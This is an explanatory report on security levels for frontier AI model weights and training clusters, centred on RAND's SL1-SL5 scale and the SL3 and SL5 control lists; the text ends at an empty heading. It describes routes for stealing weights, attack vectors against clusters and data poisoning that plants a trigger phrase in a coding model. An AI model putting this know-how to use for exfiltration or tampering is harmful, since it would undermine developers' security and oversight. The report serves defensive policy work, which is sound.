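# Security levels for AI model weights and compute clusters, and how frontier labs compare with other facilities

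## What is being compared: weights, training runs and the clusters that hold them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop their AI models on computing clusters, which are halls of servers wired together so that tens or hundreds of thousands of processors can work on one calculation. This calculation, called a training run, produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone who copies the files has the model, and anyone who interferes with the training run may change how the model behaves for everyone who later uses it. Security specialists have therefore begun to grade clusters by the strength of attacker they could withstand. Commercial clouds, university computing centers and national laboratories also use similar processors, so comparing them with the leading AI companies helps show where someone could steal a model or tamper with one.

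### Weights and training runs

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. RAND, an American research organization, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode what the model can do (RAND, 2024). Training sets their values. The cluster passes a batch of text through the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, calculates how changing each weight would affect that error (the gradient), and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume after a fault. Later runs, usually shorter, change the weights again, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

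RAND singles out the weights because they combine the results of the data, research and computing used to produce them. The computing for GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief who has the weights can use the model without repeating that work, and needs only machines to run it on and a description of its structure, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

The size of the file depends on how many weights there are and how many bytes each one takes. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how AI hardware has moved from the 32-bit and 64-bit numbers of scientific computing to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit formats. A model with a trillion weights would fill two terabytes at 16 bits and one terabyte at 8. Developers rarely publish the number of weights in their best models,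 but RAND also put frontier weights in the terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, treats this size as an advantage for the defender because nobody can memorize the weights or pass them on in conversation, as an engineer could with an algorithm, and a transfer that large is harder to hide.

How much harder depends on the speed of the connection. Copying two terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 27 minutes, but it takes about six months through a gateway that limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still keep weights outside the gateway, on their own machines and laptops, but expected this practice to fade.

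### The parts of a cluster

The NIST guide *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a scientific supercomputer into four zones: access, management, computing and storage. Staff of national laboratories, universities and Amazon helped write the guide. Guo and Tomlinson apply the same layout to AI data centers, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows customers how to build it on rented machines. The same description therefore fits many clusters, whoever owns the hardware.

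A researcher enters the cluster through a login node in the access zone, the only zone that connects directly to outside networks. Many users may share the node, and they can sometimes see what others are running. A data center that also serves the public has a second entrance in this zone, a gateway that receives requests and routes them to the servers running the model. Guo and Tomlinson consider the access zone of an AI data center more exposed than that of a scientific machine, partly because of this gateway.

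The researcher submits a job from the login node, specifying a program to run, the number of machines it needs and how long it needs them. A job scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes, queues the jobs and assigns machines to them. Because the scheduler starts programs on behalf of every user, it runs with high privileges, and an intruder who takes it over can gain those privileges.

The jobs run on compute nodes, which are servers with GPUs or similar chips that do the bulk of the arithmetic in training. During a run, these nodes hold the weights, the gradients and the current data in memory. When users take turns on the same nodes, the next user may find data left over from the previous job. Guo and colleagues recommend wiping nodes between jobs, for example by resetting the GPUs, though they concede that operators must weigh this against keeping expensive machines busy.

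A large run spreads one model over many nodes, which must constantly exchange gradients. Clusters do this over fast, specialized networks such as InfiniBand, with remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory. Part of the speed comes from bypassing the operating system's kernel, which can also mean bypassing its protections.

Shared storage holds the training data, code and checkpoints, including a complete copy of the weights. On most scientific clusters, the nodes' operating systems control who can read each file, and the storage system relies on them to do so. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine able to mount such a file system would control all the data on it.

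Administrators use a separate management network that ordinary users cannot access. It connects to controllers built into the servers, which let administrators restart an unresponsive machine or install a new operating system on it. The separation is important because, on some configurations, full administrator rights on one compute node give the same rights throughout the cluster.

Finally, clusters have connections to the outside. Data transfer nodes bring in training material and send out results, often through a special network design because a conventional firewall would slow the transfers. Software also comes in from outside, much of it open source and with long chains of dependencies. Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining program that relies on 150 other pieces of software. IAPS counts both the main network and the management network as possible routes out for stolen weights.

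Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, its power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a companion project. A comparison of facilities has to include them, because an employee with a badge and a password may be able to get in without exploiting a technical flaw.

### A stolen model, an altered run, a stopped run

Information security sorts harms by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read or copy something, integrity means that only authorized people can change it, and availability means that it works when its users need it.

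An intruder who copies finished weights out of storage breaks confidentiality. The developer still has the model, but the intruder can now run it without the developer's monitoring. An attacker can break integrity without stealing anything, by slipping documents into the training data that make a coding model write insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears. A stopped run is a loss of availability, and it can happen without an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed node can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. Attackers can cause worse disruptions. In March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic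 targets for cyber operations*.

A defense against one of these harms may do nothing about another. Limiting outgoing traffic hinders theft but doesn't stop poisoned data from coming in. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, reveals whether a saved checkpoint has been altered. But a checkpoint of a model trained on poisoned data still matches its hash. During a run, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed value to check them against. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a modified line of code, whereas poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious mark.

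Banerjee and Aarne also think the three properties get very unequal attention. Outages cost money immediately, so companies work hard on availability. RAND's report covers part of confidentiality. They know of no comparable framework that maps the threats to integrity or defines levels of protection for it. RAND was explicit that its five security levels, the best-known scale in the field, cover only theft.

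### Who runs the machines and who may use them

The comparison covers six kinds of facility, including those run by hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI.

| Facility | Who administers it | Who may run code on it |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's own or dedicated site | The lab, or a cloud company that runs the site for it | The lab's staff and the AI agents they deploy |
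| Hyperscaler | The cloud company up to an agreed layer, the customer above it | Paying customers, each in a separate partition |
| Neocloud | The neocloud, sometimes in another firm's building; the customer may run everything above the hardware | Paying customers, from single developers to whole labs |
| University cluster | A campus computing center | Researchers and students from many departments |
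| Open national-laboratory machine | Laboratory staff | Outside and in-house researchers with an approved project |
| Classified national-laboratory machine | Laboratory staff with security clearances | Cleared users whose work requires it |

Security on a shared commercial cluster depends on tenant isolation, the separation that keeps one customer from seeing or affecting another. A customer can share less by renting bare metal, which means whole physical machines on which it runs all the software itself. The provider still owns the hardware and usually the network around it.

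Academic machines, by contrast, exist so that many people can use them. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes university clusters as central services for a broad range of academics and students, and says some include nodes that individual professors own and pool. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (the name is unrelated to "frontier" AI) is open to researchers from universities, industry and government, and national facilities of this kind typically award time through peer review. The survey also includes El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, but that machine mainly serves the nuclear weapons program and runs on a classified network.

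The commercial rows of the table overlap heavily. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, lists the owner and the user of each large site separately, and the two often differ. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the Stargate Abilene site in Texas that OpenAI uses. Anthropic also uses one of the neocloud Fluidstack's sites. Microsoft is a hyperscaler but also rents from CoreWeave. Meta is the clearest exception because it is both the owner and the only listed user of its Prometheus site.

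Anthropic gets computing from several other companies. TechInformed reports that Amazon is its primary cloud provider and training partner, that it has committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and that it has signed for several gigawatts of Google's chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic also took the entire capacity of Colossus 1 in May 2026. That data center belongs to SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote in June that Anthropic had also booked space in Colossus 2, which xAI had kept for its own work.

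The categories "frontier lab" and "rented cluster" partly overlap. It is more useful to ask who else has code on the machines, who holds administrator rights beneath the customer's software, and what the lab can verify about either. The answers may also differ for theft and for tampering. Every site that serves a model to the public needs a copy of its weights, so a thief can target the least secure site. Someone who wants to alter a training run has to reach the sites where the training happens, or the data and software used there.

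### How large the clusters are

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 and Stargate Abilene with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch estimated the data center figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the actual order of the three may differ.

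The record size for an AI data center grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia GPU) at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. These figures don't measure the size of a single training run, because a site can be split among users or jobs. Epoch AI also counts buildings within roughly ten kilometers of each other as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them.

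The literature has no common standard for what counts as a "large" cluster. Epoch includes sites from roughly 100 megawatts at full buildout, while Shu and colleagues include any installation with at least 100 GPUs. Colossus 1 has over 220,000 GPUs on a little more than 300 megawatts, according to Axios. At that ratio, Epoch's threshold is some 70,000 GPUs, about 700 times that of Shu and colleagues. University machines are far smaller than the frontier sites, and they meet only the lower threshold. Cluster size hardly matters for theft, since two terabytes of weights fit on a single disk. It matters a great deal for training, because someone can corrupt a frontier run only on a cluster large enough to hold it, though a smaller cluster may well be where someone corrupts a smaller model or a later adjustment to a big one.

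### Three meanings of "less secure"

People who call one facility less secure than another may mean that its defenses are weaker, with fewer controls, slower repairs or poorer separation between users. They may mean that more people have access, each of whom could turn malicious or lose a password. Or they may mean that a breach is more likely, which depends on the defenses, the number of users and who wants to get in.

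A facility with weaker defenses can have a lower risk of a breach if attackers are less likely to target it. If an attacker tries a given facility with probability *a* and, having tried, succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of a breach is *a* × *s*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capable intelligence service is 80% likely to attack a frontier lab's site and has a 20% chance of success if it does. The chance of a breach is 16%. If the same service is only 10% likely to attack a university cluster but has a 60% chance of success, the chance of a breach is 6%. The university might be at greater risk than the lab from criminals who want free computing time, because they can use any GPU. If the lab moved its weights to the university cluster, *a* would rise for that cluster, and its past record of few breaches would be a poor guide to its future risk.

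The evidence falls into similar categories. A hands-on test measures defenses as they were on the day of the test. Rules about who may hold an account show how many people can get in. Incident records cover only breaches that somebody noticed and disclosed.

The question is whether any cluster big enough for the purpose has weaker defenses than the clusters a frontier lab uses, lets more people in, or is more likely to be breached. It has to be answered separately for theft and for tampering, with a particular attacker in mind. A facility can be worse on one of these three measures and better on another.

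## The five security levels proposed by RAND

The best-known ranking of attackers comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five colleagues published in 2024. The report uses two matching scales. Operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, describes the skill, money and time behind a single attack. Security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes the strongest class of attacker that a system is likely to stop from stealing the weights. An SL3 system, for example, is likely to stop an OC3 attack.

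A level is therefore a claim about an outcome. RAND also published a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures it estimated a system would need. A company can adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal gang because it carried one out badly, and another company may reach SL3 by different means. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so they come with no certificate to settle whether a company has reached the level it claims.

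### How RAND built the scales

RAND (2024) relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts (the total is 31 in the conclusion, with no explanation for the difference). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialized in insider threats. Almost half of the experts worked for the companies the levels were meant for. The list has no category for people who run university or national-laboratory clusters, which is a reason for caution when applying the levels to those facilities.

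With the experts' help, RAND first divided attackers into five classes.

| Class | Who carries out the operation | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
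| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access to sensitive systems |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, espionage and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, access to intercepted communications |
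| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

By definition, each class can do everything the classes below it can. The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence service can run operations in two classes. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. A state might run an OC5 operation to get the weights of a leading model, but only an OC4 operation, or none, to get a university's chemistry simulations.

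Insiders are hard to place on the scale. A disgruntled researcher may have little money and no hacking skill, but already has access that a criminal gang would spend months trying to get. RAND put both in OC3 because a robust defense against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. It also assumed that any state attacker would be foreign and work in secret. It warned that defense would be much harder for developers in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

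### The 38 attack vectors and their scores

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes an attacker can take toward the weights, in nine categories. RAND included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts testified to nonpublic cases.

For each vector, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation from each class would succeed, and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The table gives the number of vectors in each category and the scores for one of them.

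| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw for which a patch already exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering, such as phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in that system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
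| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding an additional, less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Compromising the supply chain of machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from equipment (a side channel) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
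| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising services or equipment that the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

For these scores, RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with security at about SL1. But if an attack vector exists to defeat a particular defense, such as a tamper-resistant casing, RAND assumed that the target had that defense. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them took several more steps, so a 5 for phishing doesn't mean an 80% chance of losing the model. RAND also considered whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk.

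The scores are rough, since most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND circulated tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. It then settled on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. It overruled experts only when their claims contradicted the historical record, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attackers who had already carried it out.

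### From scores to levels

RAND assigns most defenses to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack the defense is meant to stop. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so a program against insider threats belongs in SL3. Phishing already scores 3 for amateurs (OC1), so SL1 requires a second login factor.

Nine attack vectors in the table score 1 for attackers up to OC3 and higher only for states (RAND's text gives the number as eight). Six of the nine are physical or human, such as armed break-ins or training an agent to apply for a job at the developer. A company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore them. But a score of 1 covers chances of success of up to 20%, so "infeasible" means unlikely to work in a single operation.

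RAND adjusted the benchmarks over several rounds of consultation rather than applying the rule mechanically, partly because some measures work only in combination and partly because any one defense can fail. To guard against such failures, it required independent security layers, each of which should protect the weights even if an attacker has defeated all the others.

| Level | RAND's definition of the system | Independent layers |
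|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | No set number |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", meaning moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | No set number |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | 2 |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | 4 |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the few attacks that the most capable states rank highest (OC5) | 8 |

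RAND's definitions require less certainty at higher levels. An SL1 system will likely stop amateurs, whereas for SL5 it is enough that someone could plausibly claim the system stops the attackers that level covers.

Extra layers of security add more protection when they fail independently. If an attacker has a 50% chance of defeating each independent layer, the attacker will defeat two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. But if one administrator holds the keys to all eight, an attacker can defeat them all by bribing that person. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer separately and to count the failure of any one layer as a failure of the system.

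### SL1 and SL2: the basics, without insiders

SL1 is close to ordinary good practice. The developer encrypts its weights as best it can, stores them mainly in a standard cloud provider's data centers, logs access and updates staff devices within two weeks. The security team may be one person. RAND notes that organizations get many protections simply by using a modern cloud platform, and advises those at this stage against building their own security tools.

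SL2 requires the developer to apply basic security practices everywhere. Weights stay on servers, not laptops. Anyone who works with the weights logs in with a physical security key, because phishing can defeat the text messages and authentication apps that suffice for SL1. The security team searches the internal network for stray copies and has someone on call at all hours. An outside firm tries to break in before the developer treats the system as secure. A standard cloud data center still meets the physical requirements.

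The SL2 threat model does not include insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL2 allows the entire relevant development team to have access to the weights, so a developer can meet the benchmark while trusting each member not to copy them.

### SL3: an attacker who already has access

At SL3 the defender has to assume that an attacker has unexpected access, either as an employee or by using an employee's account. Even authorized staff can no longer simply read the weights. RAND gives three alternatives:

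- Staff use approved functions that return only the model's output, or the few numbers needed for fine-tuning.
- Staff run any code they like on a server that strictly limits how much data can leave, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
- Staff work freely on an isolated computer or network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out an electronic device.

RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the output-limited server, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make copies. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code. The developer would screen everyone with access to the weights every six months, and would give an elite outside team employee credentials to test what a malicious insider could do. RAND acknowledges that many of researchers' existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models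 work internally, rely on full access to the weights and would not qualify.

SL3 also rules out much of the shared computing that the lower levels accept. The weights may not be on a machine that other organizations use, which excludes ordinary shared nodes at neoclouds and universities. A cloud customer also needs a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud instead of standard AWS. Bare metal avoids sharing the machine, but RAND also forbids third-party services from accessing the weights, so a customer would have to know what the provider's administrators can access from below the customer's software.

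### SL4: limits built into hardware

OC4 attackers may have many zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days, unlike one with two, can also break the monitoring software and the second line of defense. SL4 therefore relies on hardware instead of software for protection at critical points.

The clearest example is the limit on outgoing data. Weights stay inside a protected area, which may be one machine or a whole data center, and its physical connections limit the total amount of data that can leave. RAND suggests a yearly limit of about 5% of the size of the weights, but says more research is needed to set the figure properly. For a two-terabyte model this is 100 gigabytes a year, so copying the whole file would take 20 years.

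A thief might not need the whole file. A model stored at 16 bits per weight often still works decently at 4 bits, which cuts two terabytes to 500 gigabytes, an amount that would take five years to steal under a cap of 100 gigabytes a year. Some models consist of partly separate sub-networks, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. At 4 bits, that quarter would be 125 gigabytes, which a thief could steal in 15 months. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's size. This lowers the cap to 10 gigabytes a year, and stealing the same 125 gigabytes would then take more than 12 years.

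Other SL4 measures address attackers who control several employees' accounts. A change to the code that handles the weights has to wait at least 24 hours, so that nobody can propose and approve it overnight. The monitoring logs go to hardware that prevents editing. People leave their phones outside. The security team grows to about 100 people, including at least ten with hands-on experience with state-sponsored hacking groups.

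RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not meet SL4, although a more tailored service might. At a minimum, the developer's machines would need their own room. A developer with its own building would also have difficulty, because SL4 calls for audits of the source code behind all hardware. RAND described network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between machines. But a processor normally has to decrypt them into memory to calculate with them, and anyone who controls the operating system may then be able to read them. On a rented machine, this could include someone at the provider. Confidential computing, which RAND introduces at SL4, also protects the weights during the calculation. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine's software,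 including the operating system, cannot read.

Under RAND's specification for weights, the environment generates an encryption key and never releases it. The weights stay encrypted under that key everywhere outside the environment. Inside, the hardware runs only code that reviewers have audited and signed in advance. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model on a query and returns the answer. The code cannot output the weights or the key, so an intruder who takes over the rest of the server finds only encrypted files and the model's answers.

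RAND wanted the environment to withstand someone who physically opens the machine, but the GPU versions available in 2024 did not. The environment also does not stop a customer from asking a model huge numbers of questions and training an imitation on the answers. It suits a finished model better than a training run, in which engineers keep changing the code and the processors constantly exchange updates to the weights.

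RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights. They considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

### SL5: full isolation

At SL5, weights that are not serving users stay on an isolated network. People work with them in person, never alone, and under armed guard. Protection should match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. If someone loses an encryption key, the data it protects are permanently lost, because any recovery procedure would give attackers another way to reach them.

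Several people have to approve any data that leaves, and the total is limited to 50 gigabytes a month. That could total 600 gigabytes a year, which for a two-terabyte model is more than SL4's suggested cap on network connections, so security depends heavily on the people who approve the transfers.

RAND expected training and at least some research to take place on such a network. A public service has to answer queries from the internet, so RAND proposed running it on devices modeled on the hardware security module. Banks and others use these tamper-resistant modules to hold cryptographic keys, which the modules can use without revealing. An AI version would hold the weights, answer queries and permit limited fine-tuning, with no function for copying the weights out. RAND knew of no such device, and one of the open questions it listed was how the devices could keep weights synchronized across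 GPUs during training.

In 2024 RAND therefore judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It had left out solutions that would need novel research, but developers still had to build several of the remaining ones, probably with help from national security agencies, and some could take years. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, with one-way data links and mathematical proofs that key components behave correctly. These facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software. The design covers only running trained models, so whether a frontier model could be trained at SL5 remains open. Other groups have since drawn up detailed lists of controls for SL3 and SL5, such as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

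### One company can have several grades

RAND's definitions apply to systems, and it considered five settings in which a developer needs to protect a model:

- training
- research on trained models, such as fine-tuning
- internal use by the developer's own staff
- public service through an API, the interface to which customers' software sends queries
- on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model independently

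These settings need different kinds of access. Researchers want to inspect and change the weights, a public service needs an internet connection, and on-premises deployment puts a copy in a building that the developer doesn't control. A developer might train a model in an isolated hall at SL4 and let researchers fine-tune it on a rented cluster at SL2. Calling the company "SL4" would be misleading, because a thief could steal the weights from the rented cluster.

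Suppose a criminal group would have a 5% chance of stealing the weights from a well-guarded store. If a researcher copies them to a department's cluster where the group's chance would be 50%, the chance of losing the model to a group that knows about both copies rises to at least 50%. RAND scores the search for a less secure copy at 3 for OC3 and at 5 for both classes of state operation. Because extra copies add this risk, SL2 includes a search for stray copies and SL3 keeps weights in a small number of centrally managed places. A poorly guarded copy matters less for tampering, because altering it leaves the main model untouched unless the developer later brings that copy back.

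RAND's scores refer to a single operation, so an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed than the score indicates. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. At a 20% chance per attempt, which RAND would still score as 1, it rises to about 89%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If all ten rely on the same flaw, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds stays near 10%. A defender who notices the first attempt may also be able to block the rest. Even so, a system that would probably defeat any one operation may not withstand years of attempts by several governments.

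### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed about details. Some wanted the level slightly stricter or slightly looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what would work at all. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, including the most capable states. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

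If the first group is right, much of the expense of SL4 and SL5 is unnecessary. If the second is right, nobody can achieve the security that SL5 is meant to provide. RAND's benchmarks fall between the two views, and public evidence can't easily show which is correct. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experts' scores also converged much more on what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than on OC4 and OC5. They varied most on physical break-ins, spying, supply chains and other matters outside ordinary digital security.

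RAND thought its estimates for states might well be too low, because public cases understate what states can do and market prices can overstate what an attack costs them. An exploit for a web browser flaw may cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for much less.

The experts also disagreed about restricting access to the weights, a measure that separates the upper levels from ordinary practice. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the developer drastically cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND answered that better interfaces ease the trade-off between security and access, since a researcher who can run experiments without reading the weights poses less of a risk.

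RAND called the dispute over output limits "heated". Supporters considered the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while opponents thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. A public service might struggle under such a limit. At roughly four bytes per token (a token is a word or part of one), 100 gigabytes a year is about 70 million tokens a day, or 70,000 answers of a thousand tokens each, which is little for a product with millions of users. A developer could spread the load over many protected sites, but each would hold another copy of the weights.

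The lower levels are therefore the most reliable for comparing facilities. Nearly all of RAND's experts would have agreed that a cluster without the SL2 basics is weak. But a claim that one site is at SL4 and another at SL3 depends on contested judgments about attackers whose work mostly stays secret.

### A scale for theft only

RAND restricted the scale to theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It left poisoned training data off the list of attack vectors because poisoning is less likely to form part of a theft. It also set aside the integrity and availability of models, while acknowledging that both matter. The 38 vectors, the scores and the five levels therefore cover whether an attacker could obtain the weights, but not the chance that an attacker could change what a model learns.

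RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which the original scale had also excluded. It identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five "insight security levels", which again focus on secrecy.

Some of the original measures do help against tampering. Requiring approval by two people makes it harder for one insider to alter sensitive code. At SL3, the security team also compares the software that protects the weights with a trusted master copy, and RAND notes that a developer could extend this integrity check to the wider system.

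Other measures restrict only what leaves the system. The output-limited server at SL3 still lets authorized users upload code and data, and the SL4 cap applies only to outgoing traffic. A facility could therefore earn a high grade against theft while its training runs remain easy to tamper with.

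## Control lists and government standards for AI data centers

To check whether a data center meets a security level, inspectors need a list of controls, the specific protective measures that the facility must have. For example, they can check whether two people have to approve every copy of the weights, but they can't observe whether the data center would defeat a criminal gang. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) provides such a list for SL3. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together people from AI labs, data center companies and government, released a partial list for SL5 a few months earlier. Both lists are adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls that NIST maintains and US federal agencies use.

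### How a control list works

The catalog sorts controls into families, each with a two-letter code. SC-7, for example, belongs to the system and communications protection family and covers the boundary between a system and outside networks. A number in parentheses marks an addition to a control. SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent unauthorized removal of data and to test its defenses by attempting it. Many controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in, such as how often to run these tests.

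An overlay supplements the catalog for one kind of system. It keeps the original wording, fills in some of the blanks and explains how each control applies. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the SL5 list, chose this format because high-security organizations already use the catalog and an overlay shows them only what they would have to add. But where an overlay leaves a blank, two facilities can satisfy the same control with very different settings.

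### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

RAND published its SL3 framework in August 2026. Its 262 controls are meant to stop organized criminals and insiders, and they address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. In 2024, RAND scored a similar number of vectors, 29, as giving a criminal syndicate or an insider more than a 20% chance of success.

RAND's 2024 SL3 benchmark shows how to turn a possible attack into a security test. An employee may well take a bribe, so staff must not be able to simply read the weights. An outside team with an employee's credentials tests whether that restriction holds. A written policy against bribery would not be enough to pass.

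RAND designed the new framework for organizations to adopt in steps over six to 12 months. How long a lab needs will depend on how its researchers work now. Security keys and better logs are quick to introduce, but researchers who debug models with full access to the weights would need new tools. If the framework keeps the 2024 rule that weights may not be on a machine that other organizations use, an ordinary shared node at a university or neocloud could adopt most of the 262 controls and still fall short of SL3.

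### The SL5 standard

The Task Force started in March 2025. According to Thiergart and colleagues, it has a technical group of about 100 people and a separate group of executives. It thanks contributors including OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though contributing doesn't imply endorsement. Version 0.1 of the standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026, has 43 controls in ten families.

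| Family | Controls | Example of what the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware that caps how much data can leave |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Tests on a sample of AI chips before acceptance |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features written into contracts for chips |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that refuse to run unsigned code |
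| Access control | 4 | A quarantine area for all outside data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Interlocking double doors at every entrance |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five levels of vetting |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity to one another |
| Program management | 1 | An insider-threat team drawn from several departments |

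The SL5 list is much shorter than the SL3 list only because it is incomplete. It covers measures that take years to prepare. The full standard will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information.

The draft also covers more than theft. RAND's SL5 concerns whether an attacker could steal the weights, but Thiergart and colleagues set out to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a lab's most important models, research and training data. "SL5" therefore now has two meanings, and a facility that met the full Task Force standard would be claiming some protection against tampering that RAND's definition does not include.

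Under the draft, model development takes place on a network with no outside connections. This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the models that a lab considers dangerous enough to need SL5. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training and research on how a model works internally, happens in an enclave. Only tested and signed code may run there, so researchers can't write and try out code inside an enclave. They and their AI agents run experiments in confined environments on the wider network instead.

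### From a threat to a test

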